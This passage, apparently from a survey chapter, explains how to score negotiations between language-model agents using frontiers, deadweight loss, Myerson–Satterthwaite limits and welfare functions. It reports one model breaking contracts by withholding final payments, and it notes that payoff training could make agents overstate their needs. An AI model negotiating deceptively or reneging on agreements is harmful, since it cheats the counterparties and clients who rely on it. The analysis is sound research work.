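In these tests, both payoffs are fixed as soon as the parties agree, but the value of a real contract often depends on what happens later. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models play a customer and a caterer who negotiate eleven weeks of payments and deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. Ingredient prices could change, orders could arrive short and stock could spoil, and only the caterer knew how likely these events were.

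The study used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, giving nine pairings of customer and caterer. Each pairing negotiated three times in each of six environments, of which two had no randomness, two had a little and two had a lot. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement.

To value a contract, the researchers had a language model translate it into prices, quantities, payments and clauses. A program then computed what each side could expect to earn if each side kept to the contract as long as the other did. They called a contract mutually beneficial if neither side could expect to do worse than it would with no deal.

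In the environments without randomness, the contracts were fairly close to the frontier, and some were on it. In one of the two most random environments, only three of the nine pairings reached a mutually beneficial result on average, and in the other, seven did. All nine did in the remaining four. Over the whole study, 15.1% of the agreements left at least one side worse off than no deal, which the 98% deal rate does not show.

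With only three contracts per pairing, the count of three in nine is rough. But a simple program that conceded step by step found some mutually beneficial contracts in that environment without seeing the other side's private information, so such contracts did exist.

This study also shows that the "best available deals" depend on which deals the tester considers. Sajja and colleagues could check every contract and find the exact frontier when there was no randomness. Otherwise they had to sample contracts, so the true frontier may lie further out, and the models may have fallen further short than the graphs show. They also drew separate frontiers for contracts with and without contingency clauses, such as one that lets the caterer make up a shortfall in the next scheduled delivery. Contracts with these clauses could reach higher payoffs at the same level of reliability. The models left such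 clauses out unless prompted, so their contracts look worse when compared with the frontier that includes them.

The computed values also hold only if both sides honor the contract. In separate runs with 180 prepared contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer broke the contract first in 90% of games against a caterer that honored it, usually by withholding the last payment. Even under a contract on the frontier, the caterer can therefore earn much less than the computed value.

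### How close two models came in a car sale

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, directly measured how far deals fell short of the best available ones. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, colour and warranty. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly drew new weights for how much each side cared about each term. They scaled each agent's payoff from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal contract.

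They tested two kinds of help. Some agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Some had to write a trade plan before every offer, naming one thing to give up and one to demand in return. Each condition had 100 talks. The distances were measured only for completed deals.

| Condition | Distance to the frontier | Distance to the Nash solution | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
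| No help | 0.084 | 0.240 | 5% |
| Trade plan | 0.095 | 0.255 | 5% |
| Summary of preferences | 0.053 | 0.228 | 13% |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.207 | 20% |

The summaries brought deals more than a third closer to the frontier, while the trade plans made no clear difference. The pattern was the same for DeepSeek-R1, whose distance from the frontier fell from 0.109 to 0.074 when both sides had the summaries. In one example of how plans can fail, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the seller's undid the exchange the buyer had proposed.

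In every condition, the deals were about 0.2 away from the Nash solution, one proposed fair point on the frontier. They favoured the buyer, who got 0.73 on average with the summaries, while the seller got 0.44. A deal can be close to the frontier and still be lopsided, so distance from the frontier and distance from the Nash solution should not be used interchangeably.

Once we count the impasses, the agents with summaries seem to do worse than those without help. Suppose an impasse lies at a distance d from the frontier. The average distance over all talks is then 0.95 × 0.084 + 0.05d without help and 0.87 × 0.053 + 0.13d with the summaries. The two are equal when d is about 0.42, and the agents with summaries do worse if d is larger. It probably is larger, because an outcome within 0.42 of the walk-away point would give each side at most 0.42, and the average deal without help gave them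 0.65 and 0.45.

But that reversal depends on the rise in impasses from 5% to 13%, which may be due to chance. In another experiment in the study, the same two conditions had impasse rates of 13% and 14%, and with those rates the agents with summaries come out ahead again. A hundred talks are enough to show that the completed deals improved, but too few to show whether the agents did better overall.

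The payoff scale also needs careful interpretation, because Cosentino and colleagues set the walk-away point at the worst contract an agent could sign. Every talk therefore had a worthwhile deal available, and no deal could count as harmful. A payoff of 0.65 means 65% of the way from the worst contract to the best. A real buyer who could go to another dealer would have a higher walk-away point and gain less from the same deal.

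### When efficient deals add up to waste

Each of these distances compares a deal with the alternatives in the same talk. Suppose two parties hold two talks, each about who gets one indivisible item, and no money changes hands. The first item is worth 10 to party 1 and 1 to party 2, and the second is worth 1 to party 1 and 10 to party 2. Each item goes to the party that values it less.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
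|---|---|---|
| First item goes to party 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second item goes to party 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average per talk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average if each item had gone to the other party | 5 | 5 |

Both allocations are on the frontier of their own talk. In the first talk, party 1 can get the item only if party 2 loses it, and in the second the roles are reversed. Both talks therefore get a perfect score on all three measures. But if the parties had exchanged the two items, each would have had ten times as much, so their proportional efficiency over the two talks together is only 0.1.

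We can detect this by finding the exchange rates between the parties' payoffs that would justify each deal. Giving the first item to party 2 maximises the total only if one point for party 2 counts at least as much as ten points for party 1. Giving the second item to party 1 requires the opposite. No single rate fits both deals, but one rate must fit every deal if the deals over many talks are efficient as a whole and lotteries between outcomes are possible.

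Whether a tester should demand this depends on who the parties are. If the same two parties meet repeatedly, they can trade concessions across talks, and the tester should compare their average payoffs with the best averages they could have reached. The same comparison suits a developer who wants to know how well the agents serve clients in general. If every talk involves different clients, one client's gain does not compensate another, and the frontier of each talk is still the right standard for the people in it.

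## How much value was destroyed, and compared with what?

Distance from the frontier works best for completed deals. Deadweight loss, the available joint value that nobody received, also covers failed talks. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the joint payoff the parties reached from the best they could have reached. The bicycle sale has a surplus of 10, so the deadweight loss is 2 if each party gains 4, and 10 if they walk away.

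Like the distance from the frontier, deadweight loss ignores how the gains are divided, so it is zero for the bicycle sale at any price, even 55. But if a seller who values the bicycle at 40 sells it for 38 to a buyer who values it at 35, the deadweight loss is 5, because the bicycle has gone to the person who values it less. Like the surplus, deadweight loss requires payoffs in a common unit.

### Splitting the loss into four parts

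Let S be the surplus in a negotiation, or zero if no worthwhile deal existed. Let G be the joint gain from the deal the parties made, valued as if they had made it in the first round. Let t be the round in which they agreed and δ the discount factor.

| Source of loss | When it arises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deal | The parties do not agree | S |
| Poor terms | The parties agree | S − G |
| Delay | The parties agree after round 1 | G − δ^(t−1) × G |
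| Conflict | The talks leave the parties below their fallbacks | The joint damage below the fallbacks |

A talk that ends in conflict has two of these losses, because the parties do damage and also miss the deal they could have made. The four pairs of negotiators lose the following amounts per talk:

| Pair | Missed deals | Poor terms | Delay | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
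| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pair C's one disaster left the two parties 190 below their fallbacks, and they also missed a surplus of 10. Averaged over 100 talks, that is a loss of 1.9 per talk relative to the fallbacks and a missed surplus of 0.1 per talk.

Pairs A, B and C differ only in the split. Their totals are equal again because each total is the surplus of 10 minus the sum of the two average payoffs.

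The split between poor terms and delay depends partly on which loss the tester calculates first. Suppose pair A reached its usual deal in the second round, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each party's 4 would be worth 3.6, and the total loss would be 2.8. Under the formulas above, 2 of this comes from poor terms and 0.8 from delay. If the tester calculated the delay loss first, the surplus would shrink from 10 to 9, so 1 would come from delay and 1.8 from poor terms. Either order is defensible, but two tests are comparable only if they use the same one.

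Delay also makes deadweight loss depend on how the money is divided when one party is more patient than the other. Suppose the parties agree in the third round, with discount factors of 0.4 for party 1 and 0.9 for party 2. An even split of 10 is then worth 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.85 in total. A split of 1 for party 1 and 9 for party 2 is worth 0.16 + 7.29 = 7.45. The second deal seems to waste less only because more of the money went to the more patient party.

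### Why rational parties miss good deals

As in Fearon's account of war, each party has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A buyer who admits she would pay 50 for the bicycle will probably pay close to 50. So both sides ask for more than they need, and sometimes their demands are too far apart for a deal.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. They consider one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each party knows its own value for the object and sees the other's as an independent random draw from some range, in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists. Both parties care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all of the following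 properties:

- each party's strategy is its best reply to the other's;
- neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider subsidises the trade;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and any other procedure because of the revelation principle. A mediator could ask both parties for their true values and then play their chosen strategies for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because lying would amount to playing a worse strategy in the original game. So it is enough to prove that no such mediator can achieve all four properties.

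The size of the loss depends on how the buyer's and seller's values are distributed. Suppose each value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and let x be the buyer's value minus the seller's. For positive x, the probability density is 1 − x, so small gaps are more common than large ones. If the parties made every worthwhile trade, their average combined gain per negotiation would be the integral of x(1 − x) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

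Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this case the average gap among completed trades must be at least 1/2 under any rules. It would be only 1/3 if the parties made every worthwhile trade, so they have to give up some trades with small gaps. The best possible procedure gives up those with a gap below 1/4, and the gain is then the integral of x(1 − x) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

| | Every worthwhile trade | Best attainable |
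|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trade | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Average gap in completed trades | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average gain per talk | 1/6 | 9/64 |

The best attainable gain is 84.4% of the ideal. The parties miss 43.75% of the worthwhile deals but lose only 15.6% of the value, because the average missed deal is worth 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the average completed deal.

A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied achieves this result. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12.

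If values for the bicycle run from 0 to 100, a seller who values it at 40 asks for 51.67, and a buyer who values it at 50 offers 41.67. They don't trade and lose a surplus of 10, although no other procedure would give rational parties more on average. For them to make every worthwhile trade, an outsider would have to pay in at least 1/6 per talk on the original scale, which equals the average surplus per talk from all those trades.

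### Comparing agents with what is attainable

Suppose a tester draws limits in this way and finds that two agents capture 80% of the ideal gain. Perfectly rational parties would have lost 15.6% of it, so better bargaining by self-interested agents could recover only another 4.4 percentage points. The agents have therefore captured 95% of what was attainable. It seems best to report both the 80% and the 95%, since the first shows how much value the clients lost and the second shows how much of that loss we can blame on the agents.

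Agents can also score above 84.4%. Two agents that honestly state their limits and split the difference would make every worthwhile trade. But the theorem implies that at least one of them could earn more by changing its strategy, for example by overstating what it needs. Efficiency above the ceiling benefits the clients as long as both agents stay honest, but further training on individual payoffs could easily make them dishonest.

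The ceiling differs from test to test, and sometimes it is 100%. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. The rule "trade at 2 if both are willing" loses nothing in this case. All loss may also be avoidable if the buyer's and seller's ranges don't overlap, because any price between the ranges suits every buyer and seller. So a tester who draws limits from a short list, or ensures that a worthwhile deal always exists, cannot cite the theorem to excuse missed deals.

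Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. This probably matters more for people than for most tests of learned agents, where the tester defines the payoff as the difference between a price and a limit. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) report in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that some trading procedures become more efficient as more traders join, so the ceiling for an isolated pair can be too low for a marketplace.

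### Unavoidable and avoidable loss in used-car sales

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) separated the two kinds of loss in about 265,000 negotiations between people at wholesale car auctions in the United States. Car dealers at these auctions buy from other dealers and from institutions such as rental companies and banks. Each car has a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the highest bidder and the seller bargain by taking turns making offers.

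As in most real markets, nobody recorded what the car was worth to each party. In *The losses from failed negotiations*, Larsen notes that nearly every empirical study of bargaining had assumed that no value is lost. He instead estimated the buyers' values from the auction prices and the sellers' values from their first replies. A seller who accepts an offer values the car at no more than that amount, and a seller who walks away values it at that amount or more. Because these replies only set limits on the sellers' values, the results are ranges.

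Larsen then compared three levels of gain: what the parties would get with full information, the most any procedure could achieve when values are private, and what they actually got.

| Comparison | Average loss per negotiation |
|---|---|
| From full information to the best attainable | $9–59 |
| From the best attainable to the actual result, cars sold by dealers | $377–1,123 |
| From the best attainable to the actual result, cars sold by large institutions | $223–834 |

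With full information, the average gain would have been between $2,442 and $5,045, and private information by itself accounted for a loss of at most about 2.4% of that. The total loss was 17–23% of the possible gain for cars sold by dealers and 12–20% for those sold by institutions. About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in over half of these the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

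The unavoidable loss is much smaller here than the 15.6% in the uniform example, probably because there was seldom doubt that a trade was worthwhile. The buyer valued the car more than the seller did in 82–87% of the negotiations, compared with half in the uniform example. The best attainable procedure would still lead to a trade less often than if both parties were fully informed, by 3 to 16 percentage points, but the missed trades are worth little.

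Most of the loss is therefore avoidable in theory, but better negotiators might not be able to recover all of it. Larsen's best attainable procedure assumes that everyone knows how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed, and its rules may be too complicated for a real auction house. He also cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the dealers' strategies and how much from the alternating-offer format. Researchers testing learned agents can investigate this more directly by giving the same agents the same limits under two sets of rules.

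### Where language models lose value in supply contracts

The benchmark that Liang and Xu used for supply contracts also accounts for private information. In their game, a seller can make a product for 30 per unit and a buyer can resell it for 60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment only divides it. At these prices the best quantity equals average demand, which is 80 when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If the parties compromise on 60, and demand is normally distributed with the study's standard deviation of 10, they lose about 366 in either case, out of a possible 2,161 when demand is high or 961 when it is low.

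The benchmark is an equilibrium in which each side draws rational conclusions from the other's offers and replies as well as it can. If the buyer makes the first offer, it reveals the buyer's level of demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because trade is always worthwhile and both sides know the seller's cost. For rational parties, this occasional extra round is almost the only source of loss.

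Nine models each negotiated with copies of themselves, for a total of 2,160 talks:

| | Language models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the best joint profit, if delay is free | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the best joint profit, after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Liang and Xu also break down the loss before discounting. If we add the cost of delay, which is the difference between the last two rows, we get nearly the same four parts as above:

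| Source of loss | Share of the best joint profit |
|---|---|
| Missed deals | 1.1% |
| Poor terms in deals that both sides could accept | 2.9% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 0.6% |
| Delay | 29.2% |
| **Total** | **33.8%** |

The table has no row for conflict because the parties had no way to harm each other. The benchmark, rational play, loses 3.6% through delay, so it would have avoided about 30 of the 33.8 percentage points lost.

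Delay caused most of the loss. It cost about 21% of the best joint profit when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and about 34% when the buyer's factor was 0.4. The other rows, which don't depend directly on the discount factors, suggest that the models were good at reaching deals and slightly less good at finding the right quantity.

Discounting also changes which models look best. Before discounting, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both captured 98.7% of the best joint profit. After discounting, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 79.3% and Qwen3-Max only 50.8%, mainly because Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45. Some of this gap may come from how the profit was divided. Qwen3-Max's buyers kept 91% of the profit, and the buyer was less patient than the seller in two of the four patience settings and more patient in only one.

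Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to the sellers' opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two right answers, instead of an offer designed for one type of buyer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because talks that the buyer opened lasted just as long (2.97 rounds, compared with 2.99). The models responded somewhat to the loss of value from delay. When the researchers removed discounting, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

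The loss can also depend on which model plays which role. In another 1,440 talks, the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with each other, and every talk ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max captured over 98% of the best joint profit before discounting when GPT-5.2 was the seller, but 91.9% when Qwen3-Max was. Neither the deal rate nor a single average over both arrangements would reveal that Qwen3-Max was the weaker seller.

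### A game that puts a price on conflict

In the Bargaining Table game, players can do worse than get nothing. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game from an earlier experiment with university students. Two players each have a square on a board with several discs, each with a value. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value. If they disagree, nobody receives it and both players lose 20% of its value.

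A disputed disc worth 10 therefore leaves each player with −2. The deadweight loss is 14, of which 10 comes from the missed deal and 4 from the conflict.

Since the players choose without communicating, the researchers could pair a language model with the choices the students had already made. They also tested simple programs, including a greedy one that claims every disc. When two greedy programs meet, they dispute everything and lose 40% of the total value between them. Their joint payoff was −41.6, so the discs must have been worth 104 altogether. That lets us calculate the losses for the other pairings:

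| Players | Joint payoff | Missed deals | Conflict | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 51.5 | 37.5 | 15.0 | 52.5 |
| Language model and student | 60.8 | 30.8 | 12.3 | 43.2 |
| Greedy program and student | 26.4 | 55.4 | 22.2 | 77.6 |
| Two greedy programs | −41.6 | 104.0 | 41.6 | 145.6 |

The language model and its student partner wasted less value than two students did, but the result depended on the model's size. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and its student partners earned 60.6 together, while the smaller GPT-oss-20B and its partners earned 47.3, less than two students earned together.

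The greedy program earned 37.5 when paired with students, compared with 29.1 for the language model in the same position, while the students facing the greedy program lost 11.1. A developer who looked only at the agent's own payoff would prefer the greedy program, although it nearly doubled the total loss.

The game is a limited test of conflict because the penalty is always the same share of a disc's value. Conflict therefore always makes up two sevenths of the loss, and measuring it separately adds no information to the total. The penalty is also the same whether both players claim a disc or each assigns it to the other, so the game can't distinguish aggression from politeness. A tester looking for agents that fight rarely but do great damage would need a game in which the damage can vary.

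### Combining talks of different sizes

Testers often report efficiency, the joint value reached divided by the best possible joint value. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* defines it this way for a single outcome. There are two ways to combine the numbers across a set of talks, and they can give very different results.

Suppose two agents close a deal worth 100 and miss one worth 1. If we add up the value first, they captured 100 out of 101, or 99%. If we compute the efficiency of each negotiation first, we get 100% and 0%, which average to 50%. If they instead close the small deal and miss the large one, the ratio of totals falls to 1%, but the mean of the ratios is still 50%.

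The uniform example shows the same difference. Rational parties who follow the best attainable procedure capture 84.4% of the total value. But their mean efficiency across negotiations where a trade would create value is 56.25%, because each of these negotiations scores 100% if they trade and zero if they don't. Testers could therefore report either figure as the efficiency of the same optimal bargaining.

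The ratio of totals is better for a firm that runs many negotiations and cares about the money it makes overall, though a few large deals can determine the result. The mean of the ratios gives every negotiation the same weight, which makes sense if each one has a different client and a small deal matters as much to its client as a large one does to another. It also works when the negotiations use different units, so their values can't be added.

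The mean of the ratios cannot include talks where no worthwhile deal was possible, because the tester would have to divide by zero. If the tester leaves these talks out, the score also omits any harmful deals made in them. The ratio of totals can include these talks, since a harmful deal lowers the total value reached without changing the total best possible value.

Conflict in a talk with little to gain causes a similar problem. All of pair C's talks had a surplus of 10, so the ratio of totals and the mean of the ratios are both 80%. If the talk that ended in disaster had offered a surplus of only 1, its efficiency would have been −19,000%. The ratio of totals would have barely changed, to 81%, but the mean of the ratios would have dropped to −91%.

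## Which standard of fairness should a welfare score use?

Pair D has no deadweight loss, although party 1 gets nine times as much as party 2. A tester who wants the score to reflect the division needs a welfare function, a rule that turns the parties' payoffs into one number for ranking outcomes. Stastny and colleagues list four that researchers commonly discuss. Let g1 and g2 be the parties' gains over their fallbacks, and let m1 and m2 be the most each could gain from a deal that doesn't push the other below its fallback.

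| Standard | Score |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | g1 + g2 |
| Nash | g1 × g2 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of g1 and g2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of g1/m1 and g2/m2 |

The four can disagree even in the first section's small game, where two players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S and nothing otherwise. This is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Players who can see the same coin toss can also play B on heads and S on tails, which gives them (3, 1.5) on average if the coin is fair.

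| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Product | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play B: (4, 1) | **5** | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both play S: (2, 2) | 4 | **2** | 4 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin: (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** | **0.75** |

A fair coin is the best coin by the last two standards. If the coin selects B with probability p, the payoffs are (2 + 2p, 2 − p). Their product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2. The players' shares of their best possible gains, (2 + 2p)/4 and (2 − p)/2, are equal at the same value of p.

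### The sum and the minimum

The sum suits a client who could end up in either role. A firm with an even chance of being player 1 or player 2 would average 2.5 if both players choose B, and 2 if both choose S. The usual source for this standard is John Harsanyi's 1955 article on cardinal welfare.

The main objection to the sum is that, like deadweight loss, it ignores how the payoffs are divided, so (10, 0) scores the same as (5, 5). *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, in which more capable agents raised joint efficiency but also took more from weaker partners. A sum would show only the gain in efficiency.

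The minimum protects whichever party gains least. Saglam traces it to the philosopher John Rawls, who recommended it in 1971. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, derived it from axioms as part of a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed proportion. Because the minimum gives (2, 2) and (2, 5) the same score, Stastny and colleagues apply it only to outcomes on the Pareto frontier.

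Judging outcomes by the minimum payoff can require one player to lose a lot so that another gains very little. If both playing B were worth (400, 1.9), the minimum would still rank (2, 2) higher, and player 1 would give up 398 so that player 2 could gain 0.1.

Both standards assume that we can weigh a point for one party against a point for the other. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, notes that such comparisons may serve efficiency, by maximising the total, or equity, by sharing the gains. The simplest examples are the sum for efficiency and the minimum for equity.

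### Two standards that need no common unit

The Nash product depends only on percentage changes. Moving from (4, 1) to (2, 2) halves player 1's gain and doubles player 2's, so the product stays at 4. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) presents this as its great advantage, because it lets us make trade-offs between people by comparing each person's improvement only with their own starting point.

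Nash derived the product from four requirements:

- the solution is on the frontier;
- changing a party's units doesn't change the solution;
- parties in mirror-image positions get equal payoffs;
- removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

If player 1's payoffs in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game have no fixed unit, we can halve them, and the two agreements become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The players' positions are now symmetric, so they should get equal payoffs. A fair coin toss between the agreements gives each player 1.5, which is (3, 1.5) in the original units.

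For other bargaining problems, Nash rescales the payoffs so that the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a point and (1, 1) could have a product above 1. He then draws a square around all the available points that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If every point in the square were available, the parties would have to settle on (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points doesn't change that answer.

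The halving also shows why the standards disagree. The game is asymmetric only if we can compare the players' points. In the halved version, the sum is 3 for both agreements and for every coin toss between them, and the minimum is highest for a fair coin toss. So the outcomes chosen by the sum and the minimum depend on the units, while those chosen by the other two standards don't. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes this as a split at the core of bargaining theory, between treating payoffs as numbers with no concrete meaning and treating them as measures of something real, such as willingness to pay.

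One objection to the Nash product is that a player can end up worse off when the options improve. Suppose the payoffs when both play B rose from (4, 1) to (6, 1). A coin that selects B three times in four would then maximize the product, with expected payoffs of (5, 1.25). Player 2's expected payoff would drop from 1.5 to 1.25, although no outcome had become worse for either player.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms, which give each party a gain in proportion to its best possible gain. The coin toss at (3, 1.5) gives each player 75% of its best possible gain. Under this standard, neither party loses when the options improve, as long as m1 and m2 stay the same.

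The proviso matters. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard has "resource monotonicity", which they define as no party ever losing when an outcome improves. But changing (4, 1) to (6, 1) raises m1 from 4 to 6, and player 2's payoff under the standard falls from 1.5 to about 1.43.

The standard also depends on options that neither party would choose. If we add an outcome worth (0, 2.5) to the original game, m2 rises from 2 to 2.5 and the recommended payoffs shift from (3, 1.5) to about (2.67, 1.67), while the Nash solution stays the same. Under this standard, a party could therefore gain by getting an extreme proposal added to the list of options.

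| Standard | Needs comparable units? | Can adding an unchosen option change the answer? | Can a party lose when an outcome improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash product | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | No | Only the party that had gained more |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | Yes | Yes, if m1 or m2 changes |

In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) studies a compromise that rescales each party's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, this gives 1.5 for both agreements and for every coin toss between them, so it doesn't favour any of them. The car-sale study by Cosentino and colleagues already used payoffs on that scale. Giving the agents summaries of each other's preferences helped by this standard, raising the sum in completed deals from 1.10 to 1.17, but made practically no difference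 to the minimum, which went from 0.45 to 0.44.

If the payoffs are money and the clients are in similar circumstances, any of the four standards works. If the tester invented the point values separately for each party, the sum and the minimum partly reflect the tester's choices, so the Nash product or the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard is safer.

When the agents divide money, the last three standards also agree on the best outcome, which is (5, 5) if the frontier is u1 + u2 = 10. They differ in how they weigh waste against inequality. The Nash product gives pair A's wasteful (4, 4) the same score as an efficient split of (8, 2), while the minimum gives it the same score as (6, 4). Pair A scores higher than pair D by either standard.

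### A score that accepts several standards

Reasonable people disagree about these standards, and a tester who chooses one will penalise agents that follow another. Stastny and colleagues faced this problem when they paired agents trained on different welfare functions. Their solution was to score each outcome under every accepted function and keep the best result:

normalised score = the highest value, over all accepted functions w, of (w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best outcome) − w(failure))

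Here "failure" means the payoffs when cooperation breaks down, which are (0, 0) in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game. Suppose we accept both the sum and the minimum of the players' payoffs as standards of fairness. The agreement at (4, 1) has the highest possible sum, so it scores 5/5 = 1. The agreement at (2, 2) has the highest possible minimum, so it scores 2/2 = 1. A mismatch scores 0 because it gives the failure payoffs.

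In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues replaced the minimum with the total payoff minus a penalty of β times the gap between the players' running payoffs. In a single round, (4, 1) is then worth 5 − 3β and (2, 2) is worth 4, so the equal outcome is best whenever β is above 1/3.

This tolerance is useful because a low score then means the agents did badly by every accepted standard. The score can also detect failures that distance from the frontier misses. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two agreements, (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are on the frontier, but the second has a normalised score of only 12/25 = 0.48.

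They call it unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would prefer it. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Such a function must rank (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players.

But the score doesn't show who benefits. If two agents always play B, they score 1, although player 2 gets its worse agreement every time. Compromises also score lower. The fair coin toss reaches 4.5/5 = 0.9 of the best sum and 1.5/2 = 0.75 of the best minimum, so it scores 0.9, less than either agreement alone. It would score 1 if the tester added the Nash product to the list of accepted welfare functions. Adding functions can only raise scores, so two tests are comparable only if they use the same list.

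The score is too tolerant when the parties bargain over money, because every price for the bicycle gives the same sum. If the sum is on the list, every price scores 1, even the loss-making price of 55. Pairs A, B and C score 0.8 and pair D scores 1. In such tests, it seems better to leave the sum off the list and report it separately.

### Raw payoffs or gains over the fallback

All four formulas above use gains, but testers sometimes use raw payoffs instead. Gains and raw payoffs give the same result when both fallbacks are zero, as in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, but can give opposite results otherwise.

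Suppose two parties can share 10, party 1 has a fallback of 6, and party 2 has a fallback of 0. The surplus is then 4.

| Deal | Product of payoffs | Product of gains | Smaller payoff | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 16 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (7, 3) | 21 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | 1 |

(7, 3) scores better on raw payoffs, but (8, 2) scores better on gains over the fallbacks. Ranking deals by their sum gives the same order either way, because subtracting the fallbacks lowers every deal's total by 6.

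With raw payoffs, the best division would be (5, 5), which party 1 should reject because it can get 6 without a deal. Gains are therefore the better basis for judging agents that are free to walk away. Using gains, however, means treating the fallbacks as fair. A party that starts out rich, or with many other offers, gets more from a "fair" deal, and a tester who objects to that should say so and report the raw payoffs too.

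### Average first or score first?

A tester with 100 negotiations can average each party's payoffs and then apply the welfare function, or score each negotiation and then average the scores. The order makes no difference for the sum, but it can decide the ranking for the other welfare functions.

The next table uses the square root of the Nash product, which is in the same units as the payoffs. For example, if both parties gain 4, the root is also 4. The last column scores each talk separately and counts any negative gain as zero.

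| Pair | Sum | Minimum | Root of product, from average payoffs | Root of product, averaged per talk with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.95 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The pair with the disaster ranks first in the last column. The cut-off turns the outcome at (−95, −95) into (0, 0), as if the parties had walked away, and the other 99 talks bring the average to 99 × 5/100 = 4.95.

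Leaving out the cut-off would be even worse. The product of two losses is positive, so the disaster would score √(95 × 95) = 95, and pair C would average 5.9, more than a pair that reached (5, 5) every time. Leaving out the root also distorts the score, because multiplying favors a few large gains over many moderate ones. The average product per talk is 16 for pair A and 0.8 × 25 = 20 for pair B.

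A cut-off can hide losses in average payoffs as well. In the Bargaining Table experiments by Aharon and colleagues, two students earned 23.8 and 27.6 on average, and the square root of the product is 25.7. The greedy program gained while its student partners lost 11.1, so the product is negative and has no real square root. A cut-off would make the score zero whether the students had lost 1 or 1,000. It is safer to leave the score undefined and report the loss.

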